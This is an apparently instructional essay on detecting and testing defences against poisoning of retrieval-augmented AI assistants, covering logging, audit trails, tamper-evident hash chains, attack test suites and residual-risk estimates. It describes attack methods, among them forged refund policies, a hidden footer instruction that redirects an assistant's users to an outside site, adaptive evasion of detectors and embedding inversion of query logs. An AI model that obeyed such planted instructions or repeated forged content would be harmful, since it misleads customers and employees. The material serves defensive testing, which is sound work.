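Two embedding models can agree perfectly about which texts are similar and still place those texts in completely different directions. Suppose model A gives a refund policy the vector (1, 0) and a question about refunds the vector (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.8. Model B turns every vector by 90 degrees, so the policy becomes (0, 1) and the question (−0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is still 0.8. But comparing A's policy with B's question gives

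$$(1,0)\cdot(-0.6,\,0.8)=-0.6$$

Embedding models usually differ by more than a rotation, so even the distances between texts change when an operator switches models. The operator then has to replace every stored mean, covariance and threshold.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends storing the model and version beside each vector. The number of dimensions is not enough to identify the version, since both models in the example produce two-dimensional vectors.

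During a gradual switch between embedding models, the store may contain vectors from both. A detector that ignores the model version could then flag thousands of newly embedded documents. It might also miss a poisoned one, because the mixed collection has a much wider spread. The safest approach is to keep a separate baseline for each model and each chunker, since chunk length can change the vectors even when the documents are the same.

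An operator who changes the embedding model can embed the stored chunks again from their text. Old query vectors won't work for scanning the new index, so the operator can reuse those queries only if the log also contains their text.

### The withdrawn policy that stayed searchable

Logging additions isn't enough, because a document deleted at its source may remain searchable. *資料投毒與知識庫污染* (Eric, 2026), a companion tutorial on data poisoning, demonstrates this with a refund policy. The approved version allowed refunds for 30 days. An external editor published an unreviewed version that allowed them for 180 days, and the system added it when rebuilding the searchable collection. Withdrawing that version restored the 30-day policy at the source but didn't trigger another rebuild, so the 180-day version remained searchable.

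| Stage | Current version at the source | Version in the searchable collection | Version retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| After the false version entered | 180 days | 180 days | 180 days |
| After withdrawal | 30 days | 180 days | 180 days |
| After the rebuild | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |

Eric ran the query five times at each stage. All five runs after the withdrawal still retrieved the 180-day version, and none did after the rebuild. The runs differed only in the language model's random seed, and the retriever always returned the same result for the same collection, so the five matching runs are not evidence of how often this happens in real systems. The retriever also matched words instead of embeddings, but a vector index is likewise a copy of the source documents and can become outdated for the same reason.

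An attacker isn't necessary for this to happen. Eric lists failed rebuild jobs, blocked queues, long-lived caches and incomplete deletions as possible causes.

An operator can compare the retrieval log with the deletion log to find queries that retrieved a chunk from an already withdrawn document version. The system should raise an alert when this happens. This check needs no anomaly score and should produce very few false alarms, except for queries that arrive during a normal rebuild. Both logs must identify document versions in the same way, and the rebuild log must show which versions entered each index.

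Eric also recommends running a fixed query after a withdrawal to confirm that the old version no longer appears, and checking that caches, replicas and backups reflect the withdrawal. Otherwise, restoring an old backup could make the false policy searchable again.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, so that monitoring products from different companies can read the same records. A span records one step, such as a search or a call to a language model, and a trace connects all the spans for one request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for retrieval, but by default, that span omits most of the data a hub detector needs.

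| Information | Status in the retrieval span |
|---|---|
| Identifier of the data source | Required when applicable |
| Model name | Required if available |
| Top-k setting | Recommended |
| Retrieved document identifiers and scores | Only if the operator turns it on |
| Query text | Only if the operator turns it on |
| Query vector, filters, tenant, index version | No dedicated field |

The default settings therefore show an operator that a search took place but not which documents it returned. Turning on the document field makes simple hub counts possible. Developers can add fields for the rest, although two teams may well name them differently.

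Even the top-k field is unclear. Its description is "sampling setting", a term from text generation, where top-k limits the number of candidate words. On a retrieval span, top-k would more naturally mean the number of documents requested. An operator should check which one the software records.

A separate span records calls to an embedding model, including the model's name and, if the software follows the recommendation, the number of dimensions. The span has no field for the resulting vector or a hash of the text, so it can't replace an ingestion record.

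OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts and answers by default because they are large and often sensitive. Operators can record them directly on the spans or store them elsewhere and keep only a reference. For production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage, which can have stricter access rules. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) reports that most teams eventually choose separate storage in production, but Greptime sells a telemetry database and gives no figures. The sample retrieval record also keeps only a reference to the query text, which is stored separately.

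The conventions are also unfinished. The retrieval span first appeared in version 1.40, and in May 2026 the generative AI conventions still had "Development" status, according to Greptime. Version 1.42.0 moved them to a separate repository, and OpenTelemetry no longer maintains the old page, as its *Moved* explains. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, describes the new repository's schema as unreleased. An operator who builds detectors on these fields should record the version of the conventions in each log entry, because a software update could rename a field and leave a detector with nothing to count.

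### Audit logs in vector databases

Vector databases offer audit logs, but these mainly record who used the system. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed vendors' documentation for seven products. "Partial" means the feature exists but isn't on by default.

| Product | Access audit log | Built-in check of vector integrity | Built-in anomaly detection at ingestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinecone | Yes | No | No |
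| Weaviate | Yes | No | No |
| Qdrant | Partial | No | No |
| Milvus | Partial | No | No |
| Chroma | No | No | No |
| pgvector | Depends on PostgreSQL | No | No |
| FAISS | Not applicable | No | No |

FAISS has no access log because it is a software library that runs inside another program. The survey covers only built-in features, but an operator could still add these checks around any of the products.

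Wanger describes the audit logs as records of who queried what. This covers the caller and perhaps the query, but a hub detector also needs the results, and the survey doesn't compare products on whether they log them. An operator can check by running a query with a known answer and searching the audit log for the returned chunk's identifier.

Even if the database log includes the identifier, the application that calls the database is a better place to record results. It can log which chunks passed later filtering and reached the language model, and link them to an answer. The database log is still useful for detecting someone who bypasses the application and writes or changes vectors directly.

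The search company Elastic, which isn't in the survey's table, advertises monitoring for unusual query patterns that could indicate poisoning. Elastic's *Guide to the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* doesn't define those patterns or report how many attacks the monitoring catches.

The 2025 OWASP entry recommends "detailed immutable logs of retrieval activities" for detecting suspicious behaviour, but it doesn't specify any fields or a retention period. A company could follow the advice by logging only the caller and time of each search, and still be unable to count hubs or trace a false answer.

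### How much space the logs take

Consider a system that answers a million queries a day with 1,024-dimensional vectors. At four bytes per number, the query vectors take up

$$1{,}000{,}000\times1{,}024\times4\approx4.1\ \text{GB per day}$$

If each query returns 20 chunks, and each identifier and score together take 20 bytes, the results add

$$1{,}000{,}000\times20\times20=0.4\ \text{GB per day}$$

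The total is about 4.5 GB a day, or 1.6 TB a year, which fits on a single disk. Storing it in a commercial logging service that charges by volume could cost considerably more. The record format also affects the total. Each result in the sample record takes about 73 characters, so a million queries a day with 20 results each would produce nearly 1.5 GB of results daily.

If a query averages 100 bytes, the text of a million queries takes up 0.1 GB, about a fortieth of the space their vectors need. The operator can also recalculate the vectors from the text if the model that produced them is still available. However, the text is the record that most directly exposes what users asked.

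### Keeping a sample of the queries

A sample of query vectors is usually enough to find hubs. Suppose a hub appears in the results of 1% of queries. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 of those queries, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the hub would still stand out. Keeping vectors for 1% of a million daily queries takes 41 MB instead of 4.1 GB.

Sampling works badly for narrow attacks. If ten of a day's million queries retrieve a false refund policy, a 1% sample has about a 10% chance of including any of them. An investigator relying on that sample would miss nearly everyone who received the false answer. Ranked identifiers take little space, so it makes sense to keep them for every query and sample only the vectors.

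Sampling some subjects more heavily can help protect the most important ones, but the detector must correct for it. Suppose sensitive queries retrieve a chunk 100 times and other queries retrieve it 900 times, so its query pattern differential is 0.1. A log that keeps 20% of sensitive queries and 1% of the others would contain about 20 and 9 of these retrievals, which would give a differential of 0.69. The detector should therefore multiply the sensitive count by 5 and the other count by 100. To make this possible, each log entry needs to include its probability of being selected.

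Operators who use OpenTelemetry should also check whether their software already samples traces. If it keeps only 5%, the retrieval results for the other 95% are lost unless the application saves them separately.

### What an embedding log reveals

Replacing query text with vectors doesn't make a log anonymous. An attacker with access to the same embedding model can guess a text, embed it and revise the guess until its vector is close to the stolen one. This is a form of embedding inversion. Morris and colleagues studied it in an influential 2023 paper, *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites their work as showing that attackers can recover approximate content.

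Even an approximate reconstruction may do harm. One with the correct drug name but bad grammar still reveals why someone consulted a medical assistant. Questions are also short, which probably makes them easier to reconstruct than long chunks.

Some attacks work without reconstructing the query text. A manager with access to the log and the embedding model could embed "How do I report my supervisor?" and look for nearby query vectors. If the records also contain user codes that the manager can match to names, the manager can find out who asked.

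The ranked identifiers of retrieved documents can be sensitive too. If an employee's queries repeatedly retrieve the redundancy policy and the guide to sick leave, the log reveals a lot about that employee even if it contains neither text nor vectors. Deleting query text therefore reduces the harm from a leak but doesn't remove it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that a vector store have its own access permissions and network isolation, and that operators separately secure the table that links vector identifiers to source documents. The same arrangement suits the logs, because a hub detector can run on vectors and chunk identifiers without access to names or query text. An investigator could get access to the text for a particular case, with a record of who approved the access.

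### How long to keep the logs

Long retention helps mainly with attacks that nobody notices for months. If a company deletes its retrieval records after 30 days and discovers a malicious document after 90, it can't find the people who received false answers in the first 60 days.

On the other hand, keeping logs longer exposes more people if somebody steals or misuses the logs. In *觀測性與稽核*, a tutorial on monitoring and auditing, Eric (2026) argues that neither purpose requires logging full prompts and answers by default. Logging them creates another copy of sensitive data, often with different permissions, retention periods and export routes from the original.

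Giving each kind of record its own period avoids much of this conflict. One possible schedule is:

| Record | Main use | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Query text | Investigating particular answers | 30 days |
| Sampled query vectors | Scanning for hubs | 90 days, or until the embedding model changes |
| Ranked identifiers and scores | Finding everyone who received a false answer | 12 months |
| Ingestion, deletion and rebuild records | Tracing a chunk to its source | While the chunk is searchable, plus 12 months |

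The exact retention periods are a matter of judgement, but ingestion records should last at least as long as the retrieval records that refer to them. Otherwise, an investigator may learn which chunk caused a false answer but not who submitted it. The company could also make an exception for suspicious cases and keep their query text until an investigation ends.

Legal duties depend on the country and the system. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to logs that contain personal data, which can include records with user codes. It sets no fixed retention period, but companies may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. People can also ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period of six months for automatically generated logs of high-risk systems. These include many tools for screening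 job applicants, but usually not ordinary customer-support assistants. The date the duty takes effect depends on the kind of system.

### Detecting changes to the logs and vectors

An attacker who can alter the logs can hide the evidence of a planted document. A hash chain makes most changes detectable. For each event $e_i$, the system uses a secret key $K$ to compute a tag that also depends on the previous tag:

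$$t_i=\mathrm{HMAC}_K(t_{i-1}\,\Vert\,e_i)$$

HMAC is a standard way to compute a keyed hash, and $\Vert$ means concatenation. If someone edits event 3, its tag no longer matches. Deleting, inserting or swapping events in the middle also breaks the chain.

Eric built a six-event log chain to test edits, deletions, swaps, insertions and cut-off endings. The events contained items such as a request identifier, policy version, content hash and decision, but no prompts or answers. Cutting off the end doesn't break the chain, because the first four events are themselves a valid chain. To detect this, the operator has to store the latest tag or event count somewhere the attacker can't change. An attacker with the secret key could also recompute the whole chain, so the key should not be on the computer that stores the logs.

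Storing query text outside the chain resolves most of the apparent conflict between a log that nobody can change and a duty to delete personal data, because the operator can delete the text and leave the reference to it in the log. User codes may still be personal data, so the operator can store the table that links them to names separately and delete entries from it. When the operator deletes whole events at the end of their retention period, it needs to keep the tag of the last deleted event so that the rest of the chain can still be verified.

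Tamper-evident logs don't prove that the stored vectors are correct. Someone who controls the program that writes vectors could store one that doesn't match its text and log it as normal. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) points out that cryptographic signatures don't prevent this, because a compromised program can sign whatever it stores.

An auditor can instead embed the text again and compare the result with the stored vector. But many databases compress vectors into short codes, and *Signed but Steerable* finds that this check is ineffective for these formats. This is probably because compression slightly changes even vectors that no one has tampered with, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can make changes within that tolerance.

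The proposed remedy is to recompute the compressed codes and compare those. In the samples tested, this rejected no legitimate vectors. The check can run before a chunk becomes searchable, when one site copies data from another, and during periodic audits. Its main computing load is embedding the texts again, so an audit of a large store can run slowly in the background. The check doesn't cover the links between neighbouring vectors that some indexes use to speed up search, because the text alone doesn't determine them.

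Such an audit requires the operator to keep each chunk's text, the exact embedding model and the compression settings. A text hash shows whether the text has changed, but nobody can compute an embedding from it. The audit can't detect a false refund policy that the system embedded correctly. In that case, the most useful records are those showing who wrote the policy, where it came from and that it lacked approval.

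## Testing whether detection reduces the risk

*Document poisoning in RAG systems* (aminerj, March 2026) reported a home experiment in which planted documents changed an AI system's answer in 95% of attempts. Checking embeddings at ingestion lowered the rate to 20%. A software vendor soon presented both figures as generally true.

aminerj added three forgeries to a collection of five documents. They gave a financial result as $8.3 million instead of the true $24.7 million, and presented the change as a correction approved by the chief financial officer. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, usually repeated the false figure even though the retrieved documents also included the true one.

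The embedding check compares each new document with stored ones and with others arriving at the same time. The forgeries arrived together, had similar embeddings and referred to each other. The other defences did much worse. Adding warnings to the model's instructions (prompt hardening) lowered the attack's success rate only to 85%. Cleaning the text at ingestion had no effect, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. With all five defences in place, the attack still succeeded 10% of the time.

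This is good evidence that a batch of very similar forgeries can stand out in a tiny collection, but we can infer little from it about larger ones. Five documents form only ten pairs, too few to learn how similar honest documents usually are. A commenter on aminerj's post gave the example of a database of interviews with the programmer Richard Stallman, many of which would make the same point about the name of Linux. The check might flag all of those interviews. The commenter also expected comparisons with every stored chunk to become too slow, but this objection is weaker because vector databases are designed to find near neighbours quickly.

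The percentages may also be imprecise. All of them are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 runs per defence. If there were 20, four attacks succeeded against the embedding check, and the true rate could be between about 6% and 44%. Two would have succeeded against the five defences together, giving a range of 1% to 32%. The experiment therefore couldn't show that the five worked better than the embedding check alone. If every run used the same question and forgeries, the results also show only how much the model's answers vary, not how well the check would work against other attacks.

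aminerj was open about the collection's size and called 95% the best case for an attacker, arguing that a mature collection would require proportionally more poisoned documents. That is probably wrong. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, five texts were enough among 2.7 million, because they only had to outrank the few genuine texts that matched the question well.

*How to Secure RAG APIs* (Innocent, 2026), a guide from the software company Apidog, credits the 95% figure to "research from security labs" and omits the size of the collection. It also applies the 20% figure to a different detector. The guide's sample code trains an Isolation Forest, which flags vectors in unusual places, whereas aminerj's check flags documents that are suspiciously close together, so aminerj's result is not evidence that the guide's code works. Wanda reposted the text on another site under the same title, with the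 same figures.

Intigriti's *RAG and ruin* notes that PoisonedRAG's headline success rate of 90% comes from a defined experimental set-up and is not a general guarantee.

### From flagged documents to reduced harm

ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, describes risk treatment as choosing and carrying out measures to address a risk. A company can remove the source of a risk, make the event less likely, limit its consequences, share the risk (for example through insurance) or knowingly accept it. Residual risk is what remains after treatment.

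The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines residual risk the same way in its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. The framework also uses ISO's definition of validation, which is confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A high AUROC on public search questions therefore doesn't validate a detector for a company's refund assistant.

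"The detector works" can mean any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The detector flags planted documents.
- Flagged documents stay out of answers.
- Harm falls, at a cost the company can accept.

Xian and colleagues reported high detection rates, but these support only the claim about flagging. A flagged document can still reach users if the system made it searchable before scoring it, if a cache holds a copy, or if a hurried reviewer clears it.

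Innocent's suggested tests mostly cover the claim about blocking. One checks that the system has quarantined a document if its anomaly score is below −0.5. If the detector gives a poisoned document a normal score, the test passes because it has nothing to check. Another checks that search results contain no quarantined documents. Both are sensible software tests, but a detector that never flagged anything would pass them.

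Innocent also mentions a customer-support system that blocked 47 poisoning attempts in six months, with no successful attacks. A live system can count only the attacks somebody noticed, so some may have succeeded unnoticed. Planting test documents avoids this because the tester knows where they all are.

A planted document may have no effect even without a detector. *Day 07｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰* (大魔術熊貓工程師, 2026), a Chinese-language tutorial on attacking AI agents, recommends counting separately how many attack documents enter the collection, how many an ordinary question retrieves, and how many affect the answer or an action. In the tutorial's example, a forged expense policy ranked above the approved one because the uploader could set its authority field. The example used an artificial ranking program, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't show how often real search engines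 would make this mistake.

*RAG 架構的攻擊面全解* (Eric, 2026), a tutorial on the ways to attack a RAG system, traces 15 runs of a small test system. In five runs the collection was clean, in five it held a malicious document that the search didn't retrieve, and in five the document reached the language model. The model never followed the document's instructions, so the attack success rate was zero without a detector. If a detector had been running, it could have been wrongly credited with that result.

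In other tests, many attacks succeed. Thornton reports that attacks succeeded in 9 of 15 scenarios against GPT-4o-mini. A test therefore has to run every attack both with and without the detector to show what the detector prevented.

### Writing down the threat and the pass marks

"Poisoning" covers too many kinds of attack for one test. The *RAG Poisoning* entry in MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of security techniques, includes false information, instructions to the model and fake entries, any of which may target a single query. A threat statement should choose among these attacks and specify who the attacker is, how they can submit documents, how many they can submit and what they know about the system.

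Suppose a retailer's support assistant has 200,000 chunks and takes in 2,000 new ones a day from shared drives and suppliers. An entry in the company's risk register, its list of known risks, could start like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A supplier or outside editor adds a document with false refund terms, and the assistant repeats them to customers |
| Likelihood | One attempt a year (a guess) |
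| Consequence of a successful attack | 10 false answers a day for 30 days, or 300 in total |
| Treatment | Score new chunks before they become searchable and hold back the top 1% for review |
| Alert budget | 20 chunks a day |
| Pass mark for protection | At most 15% of attacks of each kind succeed, with 95% confidence |
| Pass mark for cost | The share of correct answers falls by less than 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence |
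| Pass mark for recovery | Staff trace and remove a planted document within one working day of a complaint |

The company should fix the pass marks before the test, or it may be tempted to choose ones the detector has already met. The pass mark for protection applies to each kind of attack separately because a good average is possible even when the detector fails completely against one kind. If the detector stops 90 easy attacks but 10 attacks of another kind always succeed, the overall success rate is only 10%, but an attacker would use the kind that works.

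### Setting the threshold on a frozen copy

The tester then freezes a copy of the real collection, including its metadata, index, embedding model and search settings. The copy keeps the planted documents away from customers and lets the tester run the same attack with and without the detector. The test should use the company's own collection because detectors that worked on Wikipedia often failed on Thornton's security forum.

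To set the threshold, the company could score 10,000 recent chunks from sources it has checked and use the 99th percentile. About 100 of the chunks will score above it. A count of that size has a standard deviation of about 10, so the true alert rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%, or 16 to 24 alerts a day. Scoring another 10,000 clean chunks can confirm the rate. If the detector needs reference documents, they should be separate from the chunks used to set the threshold and confirm the rate.

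Some of the "clean" chunks could belong to an unnoticed attack, but this matters little here because five poisoned chunks can move the threshold by at most five places in the ranking, and 100 chunks lie above it.

Batches are a bigger problem, because a supplier might upload 3,000 badly extracted pages in one day and the detector could flag hundreds of them. The test should replay several weeks of real uploads in order and report the number of flags on the busiest day as well as the daily average. If the company has no plan for the busiest day, reviewers will probably clear the whole batch unread, and any attack in it would get through.

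Nobody should adjust the threshold after seeing which attacks got past it. Källman and Sjödahl tuned their detectors using the correct answers, which made their results too optimistic.

### Planting attacks the detector has not seen

The people who write the test attacks should not be the ones who set up the detector. For the refund example, they could write several kinds:

- the genuine refund policy with a different number of days
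- one document that gives false terms and calls the genuine policy outdated
- five documents that support the same false terms
- an ordinary page with a hidden instruction to the language model
- a general page that many unrelated questions retrieve
- a genuine page that somebody has edited in place

Tests should cover single poisoned documents as thoroughly as groups, because a test made up entirely of five-document attacks would favour a detector that looks for tight groups. *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, criticises earlier attacks as easier to notice because they need several poisoned documents, and presents an attack that needs only one.

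Public test suites can supply ideas for test cases. LatticeFlow, which evaluates AI systems, includes a poisoned annual-leave policy in its suite. The policy looks genuine, but a footer marked as invisible tells the model to send employees to an outside recruiter's website. SafeRAG, a 2025 benchmark based on Chinese news, covers noise, conflicting evidence, disguised advertising and texts that stop the system from answering. Disguised advertising is easy to overlook when writing tests, because the text may be accurate.

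A suite's results on its own documents don't carry over to the retailer, so the testers should rewrite its attacks to fit the frozen collection. Thornton's attacks on the network security company's collection worked only when tailored to it. Promptfoo, which makes testing software for AI applications, recommends inert data and actions for such tests. For example, a planted web address should lead nowhere, in case somebody copies a test document into the live system by mistake.

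The testers should plant one attack at a time and restore the copy after each one. Planting 300 attacks of five documents each at once would add 1,500 documents to the collection, far more than a real attacker is likely to add. Those documents could also become one another's neighbours or push each other out of the results. Both effects would distort the measured recall, possibly in opposite directions.

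The test should also include harmless documents that look unusual, such as a Portuguese manual, scrambled PDFs, lists of part numbers and lightly edited copies of the same press release. Genuine policy changes are the most instructive, because an embedding detector that holds back a forged change to a refund policy from 30 to 180 days will probably also hold back a real one from 30 to 45. The results should list the share held back for each type, since delaying a new refund policy does much more harm than delaying a scrambled PDF.

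### How many attacks a test needs

If no attack in a test succeeds, the true success rate can still be well above zero. With a true rate of $p$, the chance that all $n$ independent attacks fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 50 attacks it gives an upper limit of 6%, and the exact limit is 5.8%. Thornton's hybrid search stopped all 50 attacks but could still let through up to about one in 17 attacks of the same kind. The exact formula is better for small tests. Eric's model ignored the malicious text in all five runs, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45% on its failure rate.

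The same formula gives the size of test needed if no attack succeeds:

| Upper limit to establish | Attacks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If some attacks succeed, the upper limit rises. One success in 50 gives a limit of 9.1%. With 60 attacks of each kind, the retailer could allow at most four successes of each kind and still meet its 15% pass mark, since four successes give a limit of 14.6%.

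These calculations only work if the attacks are independent. Suppose a tester writes ten documents and runs each five times with different random seeds. If the runs for each document always agree, the test has only ten independent results. With no successes, the upper limit is then 26%, rather than the 6% that 50 independent runs would give. Writing more documents is therefore better than repeating the same ones. The documents should also vary in wording and target question, because 60 outputs from one prompt may all succeed or fail for the same reason.

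### Measuring protection with and without the detector

For every attack, testers should record whether the detector flagged each document, the highest rank that any unflagged document reached, and whether the answer changed. They should record refusals separately, because a detector that turns false answers into "I don't know" prevents harm but still leaves the customer without the refund terms.

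The testers should also compare each attack's outcome with and without the detector, to catch any new errors the detector causes. Dahal and Xiong found such errors in existing defences. If 42 of 60 attacks succeed without the detector and 40 succeed with it, the detector might have stopped three attacks and caused one new false answer, for instance by holding back the genuine document that would have outweighed the forgery. Or it might have stopped 12 attacks and caused ten new false answers, which would make it much riskier to use.

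The test also has to include human review, because at ingestion a flag only sends a document to a reviewer. The testers can mix planted documents into the normal queue without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the detector flags 80% of the planted documents and reviewers recognise 70% of those, the control stops 56% of the planted documents. A forged policy with a plausible number of days may be especially hard for reviewers to spot unless they can check with the finance team.

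### Measuring the cost

The retailer also needs a set of ordinary questions with known answers. Many of the answers should be in recently added documents, because those are the ones an ingestion check can quarantine. A test that used only questions about old documents would miss any answers lost this way.

Suppose the testers ask 500 questions. With the detector, ten answers change from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The share of correct answers falls by 6/500, or 1.2 percentage points, which seems to meet the pass mark of 2. However, the standard error is

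$$\frac{\sqrt{(10+4)-(10-4)^2/500}}{500}\approx0.0075$$

or 0.75 percentage points. The 95% upper limit for the loss is therefore about 1.2 + 1.645 × 0.75 = 2.4 points, so the detector hasn't passed yet. If the same pattern held for 2,000 questions, the upper limit would be about 1.8 points and the detector would pass.

Delay includes computing time and the time documents wait for review. A millisecond spent computing a score hardly matters, but holding a product-safety notice from Friday evening until Monday morning might. The test results should include the longest waits and the types of document affected. The company might let a few trusted employees skip the queue for urgent notices, but an attacker with access to one of their accounts could skip it too.

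Reviewer time is easier to estimate. At two minutes per alert, 20 alerts a day take 40 minutes, or about 240 hours a year if reviewers check alerts every day. The retailer expects one attack a year, so reviewers would spend nearly all of this time on harmless documents. According to Innocent, most systems aim for a false positive rate of 5% to 10%, which would mean 100 to 200 alerts a day here, far above the alert budget.

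### Testing an attacker who knows about the detector

Someone who didn't build the detector should then try to evade it. They should have full knowledge of the score and threshold, and enough time to use it. Promptfoo recommends repeating such adaptive tests on a system's deployed defences, using isolated, made-up targets.

The attacker in the test should also be able to submit a document, ask the assistant a question, see whether the answer changed and try again. A supplier with a customer account could do exactly this. Suppose each attempt has a 15% chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds would be

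$$1-0.85^{10}\approx0.80$$

Meeting the pass mark for single attacks would therefore offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true chance of success could be higher because the attacker learns from each failure, or much lower if reviewers recognise the first forgery and suspend the account. So the test should report how many submissions the attacker needed and whether anyone noticed them.

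### Tracing a false answer to its source

Detection will miss some attacks, so the company also has to measure how quickly it can recover from one. In a recovery drill, testers give a customer's complaint and the logs to an employee who doesn't know what they planted. The employee has to find the planted document and its contributor, check what else the contributor submitted, list everyone who received the false terms, and remove the document from the index, caches and backups. Repeating the customer's question, as Eric recommends, shows whether the removal worked.

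The logs record which chunks the model received, but not which one caused the answer. To find out, testers can remove one chunk at a time and generate the answer again. This works for a single planted document but fails when the attacker has planted two and either is enough to cause the answer, because removing one leaves the other.

Shapley values solve this problem by considering every order in which the chunks could be added. A chunk's value is the share of orders in which adding it changes the answer to the false one. Suppose chunks A and B are both poisoned and H is honest. Whichever of A and B is added first changes the answer, and each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 0.5 and H has 0. The exact calculation for ten chunks could require 1,024 answers, one for each combination, so an investigator would sample some of the orders instead. TracLLM, a 2025 system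 for tracing answers in long contexts, uses scores of this kind and a search that narrows the candidates to save computation.

RAGForensics, another 2025 system, starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It prompts a language model to identify which retrieved texts would lead to that answer, sets those aside and checks the texts that move up to replace them in the same way. This matters because an attacker may have planted ten documents when only five fit in the top-k. If the company removed only those five, the other five could produce the same false answer.

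Both methods identify texts that support an answer, whether or not those texts are true. If a customer wrongly complains about a correct answer, tracing will lead to the genuine policy, so someone who knows the real refund terms still has to decide which document is wrong. Tracing also depends on a complaint, and a customer who is promised 180 days instead of 30 has little reason to complain until the company refuses the refund.

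### From test result to residual risk

Suppose the retailer's test gave these results for three kinds of attack, with 60 attacks of each:

| Attack | Successes without the detector | Successes with it | 95% upper limit with it | Pass mark of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five related documents | 54 | 3 | 12% | Met |
| Five related documents, attacker knows the detector | 50 | 21 | 46% | Not met |
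| Genuine policy with a changed number | 42 | 40 | 77% | Not met |

The detector is good at stopping attackers who plant a group of documents and don't know about the detector. But anyone who can add five documents can also add one, so the risk register should use the result for the altered policy. With one attempt a year, a success rate of 70% and 300 false answers per success, the risk without the detector is 210 false answers a year, and the detector lowers it only to about 200.

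The company therefore needs another treatment, such as letting the assistant answer refund questions only from documents that the finance team has approved. The testers try 60 ways around this rule, including mislabelled documents and unusually worded questions, and none succeeds. The upper limit on the success rate is 4.9%, so the residual risk from such attacks is at most about 15 false answers a year, provided the 60 attempts represent what real attackers would do.

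The test didn't include an attacker who takes over a finance employee's account. Another commenter on aminerj's post warned that attackers can phish employees to add false documents under a legitimate owner's name. If the company expects one such attack every ten years, and such an attack succeeds 70% of the time, it adds 0.1 × 0.7 × 300 = 21 false answers a year. This untested attack would then account for the larger part of the residual risk. Finding a false document after five days instead of 30 would reduce both parts, cutting the combined total from 36 false answers a year to six.

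The finished entry could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk before treatment | 210 false answers a year |
| Embedding detector | Failed the pass mark for protection |
| Approved documents only | Passed, with no successes in 60 attempts |
| Residual risk | Up to 15 false answers a year from outside contributors, plus about 21 from compromised accounts (a guess) |
| Decision | Adopt the approval rule, require a second approver for refund terms, and accept the remaining risk for one year |
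| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Test again | After a change of embedding model, language model, chunker, search settings or document sources, and at least once a year |

The embedding detector now has little role in this entry, but the company might still keep it for subjects without an approval rule or to find scrambled PDFs.

A change to any part of the system, or to the amount of text it takes in, can make the test results out of date. Replacing the language model doesn't change the anomaly scores or recall, but the new model may be easier or harder to mislead, so attack success can change. If the retailer starts taking in 4,000 chunks a day, the same threshold will produce about 40 alerts a day, and reviewers can still read only 20. Raising the threshold to the 99.5th percentile would cut the alerts to about 20, but the detector would catch fewer attacks than it did in the test.
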